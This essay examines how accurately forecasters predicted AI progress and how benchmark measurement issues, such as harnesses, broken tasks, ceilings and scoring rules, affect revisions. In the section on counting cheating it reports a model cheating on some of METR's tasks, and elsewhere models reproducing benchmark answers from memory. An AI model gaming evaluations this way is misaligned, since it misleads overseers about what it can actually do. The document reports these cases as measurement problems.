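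When everyone moves halfway to the group's average, the most accurate forecaster goes from a perfect forecast to one that is 7.5 points too high. The forecaster who started at 70% also becomes less accurate, while those who started at 80% and 90% improve. The range of forecasts shrinks from 30 points to 15, so the group looks more certain although its average is no better. An accurate forecaster can therefore become less accurate by deferring to a group that knows less than she does.

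Rowe (1996) tested the theory of errors by comparing three Delphi-like procedures, one of which gave panelists no feedback. The experiment examined how panelists' expertise and confidence related to their accuracy and their willingness to change their estimates. The results generally supported the theory. But accuracy improved under all three procedures, including the one without feedback, so some of the improvement in a Delphi study may come from asking people to think again. Karvetski's finding that forecasters improved most when they revised on the same day fits this explanation.

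### When influence helps and when it misleads

A group's average also depends on who sees whose forecasts. If the other three people in the example saw only the forecast of 90% and moved halfway toward it, the average would rise from 75% to 82.5%. If they saw only the forecast of 60%, it would fall to 67.5%. When everyone watches one person, the group's accuracy depends heavily on that person being right. Centola (2022), in *Network Science of Collective Intelligence*, calls this concentration of influence the key network property governing the wisdom of the crowd.

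*Network dynamics of social influence in the wisdom of crowds* (Becker, Brackbill and Centola, 2017) describes an experiment that randomly assigned people to a centralised network, where a few people have far more influence than others, a decentralised network, or a control group. The researchers compared individual and group answers before and after social influence. They report that influence reliably improved the group's judgment in decentralised networks, although earlier theories had suggested it would hurt accuracy by making people's errors more alike.

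Random assignment makes this good evidence that influence can help, but other researchers doubt that the network's structure is enough to predict when it will. In *When social influence promotes the wisdom of crowds*, Almaatouq (2020) reanalysed four experiments with 4,002 people in total and concluded that the effect of structure can't be judged in isolation.

The type of question can matter more than who is in the group. *Networked crowds answer tricky questions poorly* reports laboratory experiments with a version of the Delphi method. Participants influenced one another considerably, even though they were anonymous and learned little about each other, and even on purely logical questions. The accuracy the group reached depended strongly on how "tricky" the question was, meaning how likely people were to answer it confidently but wrongly. Most of the learning came from people who admitted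 they were undecided.

On a tricky question, the people who resist influence may be confidently wrong, and they can pull everyone else's estimates toward their own. This is a serious risk for a panel reacting to a benchmark result. If the benchmark measures the wrong thing, the forecasters most sure of its importance may be the least willing to revise their estimates, and nobody can check their accuracy for years.

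Bolger and Wright (2011), in *Improving the Delphi process*, argue that panelists give too little weight to other people's views, and recommend collecting panelists' detailed reasons and sharing them with the group. A forecaster who sees only that most of the panel disagrees with her can't tell whether they have better evidence or have all made the same mistake. Their reasons might help her decide. Participants in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament could try to persuade one another.

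## How forecasters of AI progress did, before and after surprises

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament provides the clearest comparison of superforecasters with domain experts on AI, because both groups answered the same questions in 2022 and some of the answers are now known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025 and found that both groups had underestimated progress in AI.

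### Four surprises about AI

The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual results on three benchmarks and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high-school students. The figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's own summary.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
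| Score reached on MMLU (exams in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long passages) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

For a benchmark score, a percentage like this makes sense only as the chance the forecaster gave to a score at least as high as the actual one. A well-calibrated forecaster's percentages would sometimes be high and sometimes low. The superforecasters gave about 20% or less on all four questions. If the questions were independent, a calibrated group would do that about once in 600 tries. The experts never gave more than 43.5%, which, on the same assumption, a calibrated group would do about once in 28 tries.

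But the questions weren't independent, because the same improvements in language models raised the scores on all of them. The four misses are therefore closer to one large surprise than to four. They are good evidence that both groups underestimated how fast AI would progress, and weaker evidence that experts will beat superforecasters on the next set of AI questions.

### Why the two groups tied overall

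Across all 38 questions, the superforecasters and the experts answering questions in their own field were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which is small enough to be due to chance.

The questions on climate technology help explain why the experts did better on AI but not overall. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024. The superforecasters' median forecast had been $4.50 and the experts' $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with median forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. On these questions, as on AI, the experts expected more technological change than the superforecasters did, so they were more accurate only when change came quickly.

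It is hard to identify good AI forecasters from a few accurate forecasts. Someone who gave a high probability to an AI winning olympiad gold may understand AI well, or she may expect every technology to advance quickly. Her forecasts about slow-moving subjects would help show which.

Individual participants of both kinds failed to beat two simple algorithms, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The institute explains that many questions concerned unlikely events, which didn't happen, or quantities that kept moving slowly in the same direction. The no-change algorithm must have done badly on benchmarks that were rising fast, so its good overall result came mostly from other subjects. The participants did far better than educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

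Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, over five times the gap between the best and worst groups. But the medians didn't clearly beat the extended trend. A median mainly cancels errors in opposite directions, so it helps little when nearly everyone in a group expects too little progress.

The institute also looked for a link between accuracy on these questions and beliefs about catastrophe by 2100, but the correlations were all close to zero. Short-run accuracy in this tournament is therefore very little help in deciding whom to believe in the long-run dispute about AI.

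### What four months of argument changed

The organisers gave participants several chances to revise. People first forecast alone, then joined online groups made up of either superforecasters or experts. Later, each group of superforecasters merged with a group of experts, and the members debated again before submitting new forecasts. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes these stages and adds that the organisers offered prizes for accuracy on questions about 2024 and 2030.

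Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that the experts were more worried than the superforecasters about threats to humanity, especially long-run threats from AI. The two groups had four months to change each other's minds and incentives to share their best arguments, but neither materially changed the other's views.

By contrast, the superforecasters revised their MATH forecasts substantially, perhaps more because of news than persuasion. At the first stage, typically in July 2022, their 95th percentile forecast for the best score in 2024 was 55%. But Google's Minerva model had just reached 50.3%, up from a previous record of about 7%. Many of them seem to have missed this result, possibly because they ran short of time. The experts gave much higher forecasts from the start, perhaps only because they had heard about Minerva.

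By the final stage, typically in October, the superforecasters had raised their forecasts considerably to account for the news. This must have helped, because the record passed 55% within a year. But they were still too cautious about further progress. According to the 2025 scoring, they had given only a 9.3% chance to the score that AI systems reached.

Experts can also know about unpublished results. One participant declined to forecast MMLU because he had learned GPT-4's result months before the public did. If he had answered, he would have looked like an excellent forecaster, but his score would not have measured his judgment.

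### Opposite errors on Metaculus

The four AI questions in the 2022 tournament all concerned what AI systems could do. On Metaculus, a website that combines forecasts from anyone who wants to make them, people have also forecast the computing power, research and money that would accompany those abilities. In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) examined 111 questions that Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation, commissioned in 2019. By June 2023, 69 of them had resolved. Prieto mostly scored the site's combined forecast at the time each question closed.

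To check for bias, he found where each result fell in the forecast's percentiles. If forecasters expect too little progress, results will cluster at the high percentiles. Across all 69 questions, he found no evidence of clustering at either the high or the low end.

That even result combined errors in opposite directions. Forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. They may also have slightly overestimated economic measures such as technology companies' market value, but this could have been chance. A forecaster who responded to the misses on benchmarks by raising all her AI forecasts would have made some of them worse.

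Prieto doubts that all these measures are good indicators of AI progress. One set of questions concerned the world's 500 fastest supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations. The number of papers in a six-month period can depend on conference deadlines. Most of the questions also closed before, or very soon after, ChatGPT and GPT-4 were released, so the pattern may not hold for later years.

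The forecasts were not very accurate, despite the prize money. Prieto used a log score, on which zero means no better than spreading probability evenly over the allowed range, and higher is better. The forecasts averaged 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all questions about quantities on the site, and about 30% of them did no better than an even spread. When forecasters expected too much, they often missed badly. More results fell below their 10th percentile than between their 10th percentile and their median, while a calibrated forecaster would have four times as many results between the two as below the 10th percentile.

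Smaller contests produced better scores. In late 2019 and early 2020, a mix of top Metaculus forecasters and AI safety experts averaged 1.77 on 11 questions about quantities, also without sign of bias. *Measurement in AI Policy* (2020) reports an average Brier score of 0.146 on the questions that had resolved in a tournament Metaculus ran with the AI Index from December 2018 to December 2019. If that score counts the error on only one of a question's two answers, as Metaculus scores usually do, it equals 0.29 on the scale used here, where a 50% forecast scores 0.5. The questions differed between contests, so we can't tell whether the forecasters were better or the questions were easier.

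Prieto also mentions a March 2023 analysis that looked directly at revision on Metaculus and found that forecasts were less accurate on AI questions with more updates. This analysis compared questions rather than people, so it is compatible with the Good Judgment Project's finding that people who revised more often were more accurate. A question that is often in the news attracts many revisions and is probably hard to answer, even if each person who revises improves her forecast.

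### One-year forecasts for 2025

Short-term forecasts can be checked for accuracy before the subject has changed completely. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, written with the AI Futures Project and the AI Digest, analyses a survey in which people forecast a year of AI progress. One purpose of the survey is to track a scenario in which AI systems automate AI research and then quickly become more capable.

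One forecaster's results show how hard it can be to score even a one-year forecast. He expected annualised AI revenue to grow from about $4.5 billion to about $17 billion during 2025, but by the organisers' count it reached about $30.5 billion. He also somewhat overestimated public attention to AI. His errors therefore didn't fit the simple idea that benchmark scores rise quickly while effects on the world follow slowly.

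But the starting figure, which came with the question, may have been wrong. By another estimate, revenue at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. If he had applied the same growth rate to that figure, he would have forecast about $24 billion, and his shortfall would have been 21% instead of 44%. So about half of his apparent error may have come from the starting figure.

### A contest that began with a large miss

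Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, ran a contest that, unlike these, lets us compare forecasts made before a surprise with forecasts made for the next round. In August 2021 his research group commissioned forecasts through Hypermind, a site that pays forecasters for accuracy. Between 60 and 70 people forecast the best score any AI system would reach on each of four benchmarks by June 30 of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025.

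| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Recognising actions in videos | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Classifying images altered to fool the system | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The results on MATH and MMLU both fell outside the forecasters' 90% ranges. On MATH, the forecasters had expected 52% in June 2025, the last deadline, but Google's Minerva nearly reached that score by the first deadline, in 2022. Google released Minerva's result on the day the 2022 question closed. If it had come out a day later, it would not have counted for that question, but the forecasts for later years would have looked just as wrong.

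The prizes were small, at about $20 per person per question, and Hypermind's software sometimes prevented people from entering wide enough ranges. But these problems can't explain the whole miss. Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a team with a strong forecasting record, about $2,500 to forecast MATH scores in 2026. Samotsvety had no such limits on its ranges, yet the actual 2022 score was near the 75th percentile of its forecast for 2026.

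Steinhardt had expected even slower progress than the Hypermind forecasters did, and he was surprised when they predicted more than 50% on MATH by 2025. He suspects that most machine-learning researchers would also have done worse than the forecasters, but nobody can check this because neither he nor those researchers had recorded numerical forecasts.

### The next round

In July 2022, about two weeks after the miss, Steinhardt published his own forecasts for June 2023. *Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023* (Steinhardt, 2022) explains how he and his students reached them in a one-hour meeting.

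Since March 2021, the record score on the MATH benchmark had risen by about 2.9 percentage points a month. At that rate it would reach 85% in a year, but scores on other benchmarks had usually risen more slowly after an early jump. Steinhardt therefore guessed that progress would continue at 60% of its earlier pace, which gave 71%. He also listed the improvements that researchers could easily make to Minerva and guessed that together they would add 21 points if a large laboratory tried, which again gave 71%. He allowed a 12% chance of no significant progress, considered that he had underestimated progress before, and settled on a median of 71%. After seeing that the Metaculus median was 74%, he raised his own to 73%.

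For MMLU, he noticed that Chinchilla, the best model overall, was weak in science and mathematics, which made up a third of the exams. Minerva scored about 20 points higher on those. A single model that matched Minerva on those exams and Chinchilla on the rest would therefore score 74.2%, almost seven points above the record, without any new ideas. Allowing for further progress, he forecast 82%.

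The table compares these forecasts with two simple rules and with the results.

| Forecast for June 30, 2023 | MATH | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| No change from June 2022 | 50.3% | 67.5% |
| Earlier trend continues | 85.1% | 81.9% |
| Hypermind, July 2022 | 64.1% | 72.5% |
| Metaculus, July 2022 | 74% | close to 82% |
| Steinhardt, July 2022 | 73% | 82% |
| Result | 69.6% | 86.4% |

Steinhardt's median forecasts were 3.4 points too high on MATH and 4.4 points too low on MMLU. The results fell at the 41st and 66th percentiles of his forecasts, well inside his expected ranges. He judged that the Metaculus forecasters had done slightly better.

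*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* cites these contests as evidence that experts and superforecasters systematically underestimate progress on benchmarks, with results in the far right tail of their forecasts. That describes the 2022 miss well, but not what Steinhardt and the Metaculus forecasters did a year later, which is more relevant to the question of revision.

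### Did revising help?

In 2021, the Hypermind forecasters expected a score of 21% on MATH in June 2023. By July 2022 they had raised this to 64.1%, which cut their error from 49 percentage points to under 6.

Most of that improvement took no skill, because the record was already 50.3% and anyone who read the news could have added 29 points to the old forecast. The other 14 points depended on judging what would happen next. The forecasters still did well, because assuming no change would have left an error of 19 points. Steinhardt thought their final MATH forecast was better than his own, since they gave a narrower range and the result fell inside it.

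On MMLU, the forecasters revised too little. Their median forecast in July 2022 was only five points above the record, and the record rose by 19. The forecast was even below the 74.2% implied by combining the strengths of two existing models, as Steinhardt pointed out at the time. Hypermind's forecasts stayed open until mid-August, a month after he published his reasoning, and the result still fell far outside their range.

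The Hypermind forecasters were apparently more accurate than Steinhardt before the surprise and less accurate afterwards, at least on MMLU. Someone studying rank persistence would look for reversals like this, but this is only one example with two questions. Steinhardt chose to publish forecasts after thinking hard about his mistake, and he had help from his students and from Metaculus. The Hypermind forecast combined many people's answers, and one participant wondered whether some were left over from the previous year. If so, the group did badly partly because some members hadn't revised their forecasts at all.

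Steinhardt also checked whether he had been right for the right reasons. He attributed about eight points of the increase in the MATH record to OpenAI training GPT-4 to write out its solutions step by step, and most of the rest to a larger model trained on more data. He had foreseen most of these improvements, but had forgotten that new models would train on more data. He had also expected gains from better ways of choosing among a model's many answers, which OpenAI achieved only with training data that the contest's rules didn't allow. His median forecast was therefore within four points of the result partly because he reasoned well and partly by luck.

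His ranking of the groups held up, even though it was based on only two questions. In 2023 he placed the tournament's AI experts above its superforecasters. Their forecasts were for 2024, so he could compare them only with newer forecasts on Metaculus. He thought the experts' medians were sensible but their ranges were too narrow. The experts also came out ahead on both MATH and MMLU in the 2025 scoring.

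After the 2022 results, the Metaculus forecast for when an AI system would win gold at the mathematical olympiad moved from about ten years away to about seven. AI systems reached gold-level performance three years later. The revision closed less than half of the gap between the original forecast and the outcome, even though AI systems had just improved rapidly on MATH, which tests a closely related skill. That doesn't prove the forecasters underreacted to the evidence they had, since a good forecaster can still be unlucky on one question.

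### What the expert panel has revised

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel should eventually provide much better evidence. The question it repeated in spring 2026 was about AI's effect on society by 2040. Panelists assigned probabilities to the levels of a scale that the forecaster Nate Silver devised for ranking technologies. Credit cards are at level 7, a "technology of the decade", electricity at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. The Forecasting Research Institute reports how the average expected level changed over nine months among people who answered both times.

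| Group | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

These averages suggest a small, steady rise, but individuals moved in both directions. 74% of participants stayed within one level of their earlier answer, 15% rose by more than that, and 11% fell by more than that. Some of those who moved this much must have learned something or thought harder about the question. Others may have just given a different answer to a vague question they had last seen nine months earlier. People whose first answer was unusually high or low for no good reason would tend to move back toward the middle even if nothing had happened in AI.

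The experts mostly became surer that AI would be a very important technology, but not much surer that it would transform civilisation. The share who considered level 8 most likely grew from 38% to 53%. The average chance they gave to level 9 or above rose only from 32% in the first wave, according to Murphy and colleagues, to 35% in spring 2026, although not exactly the same experts answered both times.

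The superforecasters' larger revision makes sense because their 2022 forecasts had underestimated progress on AI benchmarks by more than the experts' had. In that year's tournament, they gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) existed, compared with the experts' 9%. By spring 2026, the panel's superforecasters gave a median date of 2047 for AI systems that outperform skilled professionals in essentially all non-physical work, while its experts gave 2050. Both dates assume that such systems arrive before 2100.

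The comparison is loose because the questions differ, as do some or all of the forecasters. It also can't show whether the superforecasters have become more accurate, because they would revise upward by more than the others whether they had learned from their mistakes or were overcorrecting for an embarrassing result.

### Forecasts that results overtook

The panel's near-term forecasts are easier to check. In the late 2025 survey, the median expert expected the best score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concludes that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

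A reader of that report pointed out that there were only 15 problems. A score of 33% therefore means five correct solutions, and 14% means about two. Before GPT-5.2, the four leading models had each solved only one problem, and together they had solved three different ones. The new model added two to the number solved by any AI system. The expert median was clearly too low, but a gap of three problems gives little idea of how wrong the experts were about AI in general.

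Similarly, METR's longest time horizon at 80% success jumped from 1.5 hours to 3 hours and 6 minutes when METR added Mythos shortly before the spring 2026 survey closed. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, the median superforecaster 3.5 hours and the median member of the public 3 hours. AI systems had already passed the public's median and covered 84% of the increase that experts expected, with more than seven months of the year left. This suggests that the medians were too low, but their final accuracy won't be known until the year ends.

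The experts' longer forecast suggests that they expected progress to slow sharply. They gave a 50% chance that the horizon would reach eight hours by 2030. Their medians imply about 1.2 doublings in the last eight months of 2026, from 1.5 hours to 3.4, and about the same number in the following four years, from 3.4 hours to 8. The superforecasters' median date for eight hours was 2028, which implies a much milder slowdown.

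Panelists may have only partly revised their views, updating their forecasts for the current year, where they had the latest result, and leaving their long-run forecasts mostly unchanged. It's also possible that progress will really slow down, and medians from separate questions don't have to fit together like one person's forecasts.

### Dates that moved in opposite directions

In 2026, AI forecasters also revised their estimates in different directions. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, moved its dates earlier, while the Metaculus date for "weakly general AI" moved later.

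Both forecasters may have read the year's news correctly, because the milestones are different and a date can move later without anyone becoming more pessimistic about progress. Suppose a forecaster thinks a milestone has a 20% chance of arriving in any given year. Her median is about 3.1 years away. If a year passes without the milestone arriving and nothing else changes, her median is still 3.1 years away, so the date has moved a year later. Even if she became somewhat more optimistic and raised the yearly chance to 25%, her date would still move about four months later.

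The two dates also come from different processes. At AI Futures, a few researchers maintain and explain their own estimates. Metaculus combines the forecasts of a crowd, and its date can change because people join or leave, even if no one revises their forecast. We therefore can't use a change in that date to measure how much any individual revised.

Neither revision has been scored yet. To find out whether revising made a forecaster more accurate, we need her old forecast, her new forecast and the outcome, all for the same question. The panel has both forecasts only for AI's effect on society by 2040. The questions that close at the end of 2026 will soon have answers, but as of the spring survey the panel had asked each one only once.

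There also appears to be no published scoring of individual panelists. The institute has said it looks forward to identifying who was most accurate on questions such as LiveCodeBench Pro. Knowing who they are could be informative, because the experts disagree so much. When asked how likely AI is to solve or substantially help to solve one of mathematics' Millennium Prize Problems by 2040, a quarter of them gave more than 81% and another quarter gave less than 30%.

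*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends frequent tournaments on AI milestones that are six to 24 months away, with separate records for machine-learning researchers, superforecasters and prediction markets. To judge revisions, the organisers would also have to ask the same people the same question at least twice before it closes. If the institute asked every panelist in the autumn to forecast the end-2026 time horizon again, it could compare each person's two answers with the result in January and see whether the panelists who were closest in the spring were still closest after Mythos.

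## How much a benchmark result should count

A panelist who updates her forecast after a new benchmark result has to decide how much weight to give it. To produce the result, testers run an AI system on a set of tasks with particular software and limited computing power. They mark its answers, combine the marks into one score and compare it with earlier scores. The forecaster then infers what the system can do, and from that how likely some milestone has become. A mistake at any step can make her revise too much or too little, even if she applies Bayes' rule correctly.

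Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, writes a score roughly as

Score = h(ability; set-up, computing budget, scoring procedure) + error,

where h depends on the benchmark and its version. Costa doesn't estimate h. The formula is useful as a list of what has to stay the same before a higher score means greater ability.

### Two scores for one system

ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of unfamiliar puzzle games in which an AI system has to work out the rules and the goal. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two scores for the system, 62.7% and 99.9%.

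The difference came from the harness, the software that shows the system each game and passes on its moves. ARC Prize's standard harness lets a system carry forward only the notes it saves. Its Provider Adapter harness also preserves the system's private reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
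| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Five weeks earlier, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had argued that the standard harness understated what OpenAI's systems could do. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once a conversation passed 175,000 characters. As a result, GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI system, had to work out each game again on every turn. Changing both settings raised its score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but its own products use the same settings.

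The right score for a forecaster depends on her question. The standard harness is the same for every company's system, so it is better for comparing them. The adapter is probably a better guide to what customers will get. The serious mistake is to compare scores from different harnesses. According to TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many people compared Astra's 99.9% from the adapter with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% from the standard harness, and TNW's own launch coverage did too. That comparison gives a gain of 92 points, but the gain on the standard harness was 55.

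### When the tasks are wrong

In May 2026 an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of FrontierMath's problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. A corrected version followed in June. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists 135 corrected problems and 12 deleted ones, together 42% of the original 350.

In Tier 4, the hardest part of the benchmark, Epoch corrected or deleted 19 of 50 problems. If correct answers to all 19 had been marked wrong, a perfect system would have scored only 62%. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026) reports that the correction raised all systems' scores but left their rankings mostly unchanged. The correction therefore mattered a great deal for judging forecasts of particular scores, though little for judging which system was best. A panelist who raised her FrontierMath forecast that June may have been allowing for the new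 answer key.

SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems from real software projects, had similar faults. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that engineers examined 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). Many had tests that rejected correct solutions, for example for not using a function name that the problem had never mentioned.

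OpenAI had picked problems that AI systems often failed, so the error rate for the whole benchmark is lower than 59.4%. But if the 82 problems, 16% of the 500, were impossible to solve, no system could honestly score above about 84%, and the record was already 80.9%. The record had risen by only six points in six months, which a forecaster could easily have read as a slowdown in AI progress.

Other faults raised scores. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems the company considered almost impossible. In one case, the tests required a parameter that the problem didn't mention, and the model recalled it from the software's release notes. All three systems that OpenAI probed could reproduce some problems or solutions from memory. By early 2026, a higher score could therefore mean better programming or better recall of published answers.

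OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. This estimate lies between the results of two reviews of those tasks. AI agents and a researcher found 200 broken tasks in one review, and engineers found 249 in the other. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the LessWrong forum, puts the share of unsolvable tasks at 15% to 24%.

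The best score on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a system that solved only sound tasks could score at most 70%, so at least ten points of the 80.3% must have come from broken tasks. Some of the broken tasks had tests too weak to catch an incomplete solution.

### How to count cheating

Even when the tasks are sound, testers must decide what counts as a success. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on some of METR's tasks, and METR (2026) calculated the model's 50% time horizon in three ways.

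| How METR treats cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the tasks' reliable range |

METR estimates a horizon by fitting a curve to successes and failures on tasks of different lengths, then finding the length at which the system would succeed half the time. A few long tasks can change this estimate a lot, and METR had no data for several of them after excluding the cheating attempts.

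Counting cheating as failure may understate the system's ability, since it might have managed some of those tasks honestly, while counting it as success credits the system with work it didn't do. The gap between 11.3 and 270 hours is about 4.6 doublings. If horizons double every four months, changing only the marking rule shifts the result by about a year and a half of progress. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust, so a forecaster shouldn't treat any of them as robust either.

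### Scores that change afterwards

Testers also revise old results. Costa compared seven systems that METR had measured with both version 1.0 and version 1.1 of its time-horizon test. Each doubling on the old version corresponded to about 1.2 doublings on the new one, so two systems whose horizons differed eightfold on the old version would differ about twelvefold on the new. Anyone who combined old and new figures in one trend would mistake part of the difference between versions for progress. Because Costa had only seven systems to compare, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 1.02 to 1.39.

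In March 2026 METR made another correction, which lowered its estimates for recent systems by up to 20%. A 20% reduction is equivalent to about 40 days of progress for a quantity that doubles every four months. This should hardly affect forecasts for 2040, but it could reverse the answer to a question about whether the horizon will pass a threshold by the end of the year. Organisers can avoid arguments by specifying in the question which version of the test will be used.

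### Near the top of the scale

With the Provider Adapter, Astra scores between 96.7% and 99.9% whatever its reasoning effort. On the standard harness, effort makes a large difference to the score. A score near the ceiling shows that a system has at least a certain level of ability, but gives almost no information about how far above that level it is.

OpenAI says Astra reached the ceiling on three benchmarks, scoring 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 and 100% on ExploitBench. FrontierMath Tier 4 has about 40 problems, so 98% means Astra missed one. Its successor can gain one problem at most, and would gain it whether AI had improved slightly or enormously, so the successor's score should barely change anyone's view of the pace of progress.

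Testers can sometimes learn more from a test like this by measuring something else too. ARC Prize also counted moves and found that Astra, with the adapter, needed fewer than the typical human on 96% of levels. But ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra is AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the world. Better scoring can't change that, so a forecaster still has to judge how well success in such games predicts success elsewhere.

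### An audit of the forecasting record

Costa set out to forecast AI milestones from public data and concluded that the data couldn't support the analysis without strong extra assumptions. His record runs to August 12, 2026, and covers 62 systems, 12 benchmark versions and 144 events, such as releases, results and corrections.

Some forecasters assume that ability grows with the computing power used in training. Checking this against time horizons requires both figures for the same system, and Costa had both for only seven. He found no estimate of training computing power for 19 of the 27 closed systems, whose developers don't release the trained model. For the 35 systems that anyone can download, he had estimates of computing power but no METR horizons.

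The evidence also came from few sources. METR's time-horizon work supplied 52 of the 71 quantitative observations (73%). By a standard measure of concentration, the evidence was about as diverse as if it had come from 1.85 equally large sources. METR's results are useful, but they rely on one set of tasks, so a flaw in those tasks could affect all of them.

Costa works alone, and his paper is a preprint. He chose many of the systems because he needed them for his planned analysis, so the 73% may not hold for the field as a whole. Laboratories may also have much better private data. Costa doesn't conclude that forecasting AI is impossible, but he wants forecasters to state the test version, harness, computing budget and scoring procedure behind each forecast, and to check their methods against later results.

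### Joining many tests into one index

A forecaster can rely less on any single test by combining many. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. They assume that

Score = σ(slope × (ability − difficulty)),

where σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0% to 100%. A system whose ability equals a test's difficulty scores 50%. If it is half a unit better and the test's slope is 2, it scores 73%.

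Suppose one system took tests A and B, and another took tests B and C. Their results on B show which system is more able, and with that known, their results on A and C show which of those tests is harder. The researchers found the abilities, difficulties and slopes that best fitted 1,324 scores from 179 systems on 38 tests. They left out systems with scores on three tests or fewer because these would have overlapped too little with the others.

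The index allows comparisons over many years, even though old systems fail today's tests and new ones get nearly everything right on the old tests. It also accounts for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of METR's time horizons. Forecasters can use it to quickly check a surprising score. If a system does far better on one test than its other results predict, the system may be specialized, or the test may be flawed.

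The index can't remove faults that many tests share. Many of its scores come from outside sources that set up the tests in different ways. If systems have memorised the answers to several tests, the index will count this as ability. The index also depends on which tests are included, and splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight without adding information. The newest tests probably look harder than they are, because few systems have done well on them yet.

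A single overall score also doesn't show how models differ by skill. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI in math* put Astra first overall with 166, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 with 164. On software engineering alone, Fable 5.1 led 167 to 164. Someone using the overall index to forecast AI's effect on programming would have picked the wrong leader.

### The dispute over the trend

How surprising a result is depends on what the forecaster expected, and many people get their expectations from METR's trend. According to its critics, METR's 2025 study found that time horizons had doubled every seven months since 2019. A straight line fitted the logarithms of the horizons with an R² of 0.98, where 1 is a perfect fit. Time horizons can keep growing, unlike percentage scores, which can't show exponential growth for long because they stop at 100%.

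Ho and colleagues' index supports this picture with a wider set of tests. The best systems' ability has risen by about 0.55 units a year, which would double the time horizon roughly every four months by the paper's conversion formula. The researchers also found that progress had nearly doubled in speed from April 2024. But in simulations where progress never sped up, their method wrongly detected an acceleration 38% of the time. Even if it never missed a real acceleration, it would be only 2.6 times as likely to report one when progress had sped up as when it hadn't.

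In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) argue that the same horizons fit a sigmoid, a curve that rises quickly and then levels off. They fitted one to METR's 15 leading systems and found that growth had started to slow in June 2025. The sigmoid's average squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential.

That comparison favours the sigmoid unfairly, as Ge and colleagues acknowledge. They fitted their curve to the horizons, while METR fitted its line to the logarithms of the horizons. Suppose a curve predicts 2 hours for a system that manages 3 hours, and 20 minutes for an early system that manages 2 minutes. The first error is larger in hours, but the tenfold error on the early system is much larger in logarithms. A curve fitted in hours will therefore follow the most recent systems closely and can be badly wrong about the early ones.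 The sigmoid also has an extra parameter, and both groups tested their curves on the data they had used to fit them.

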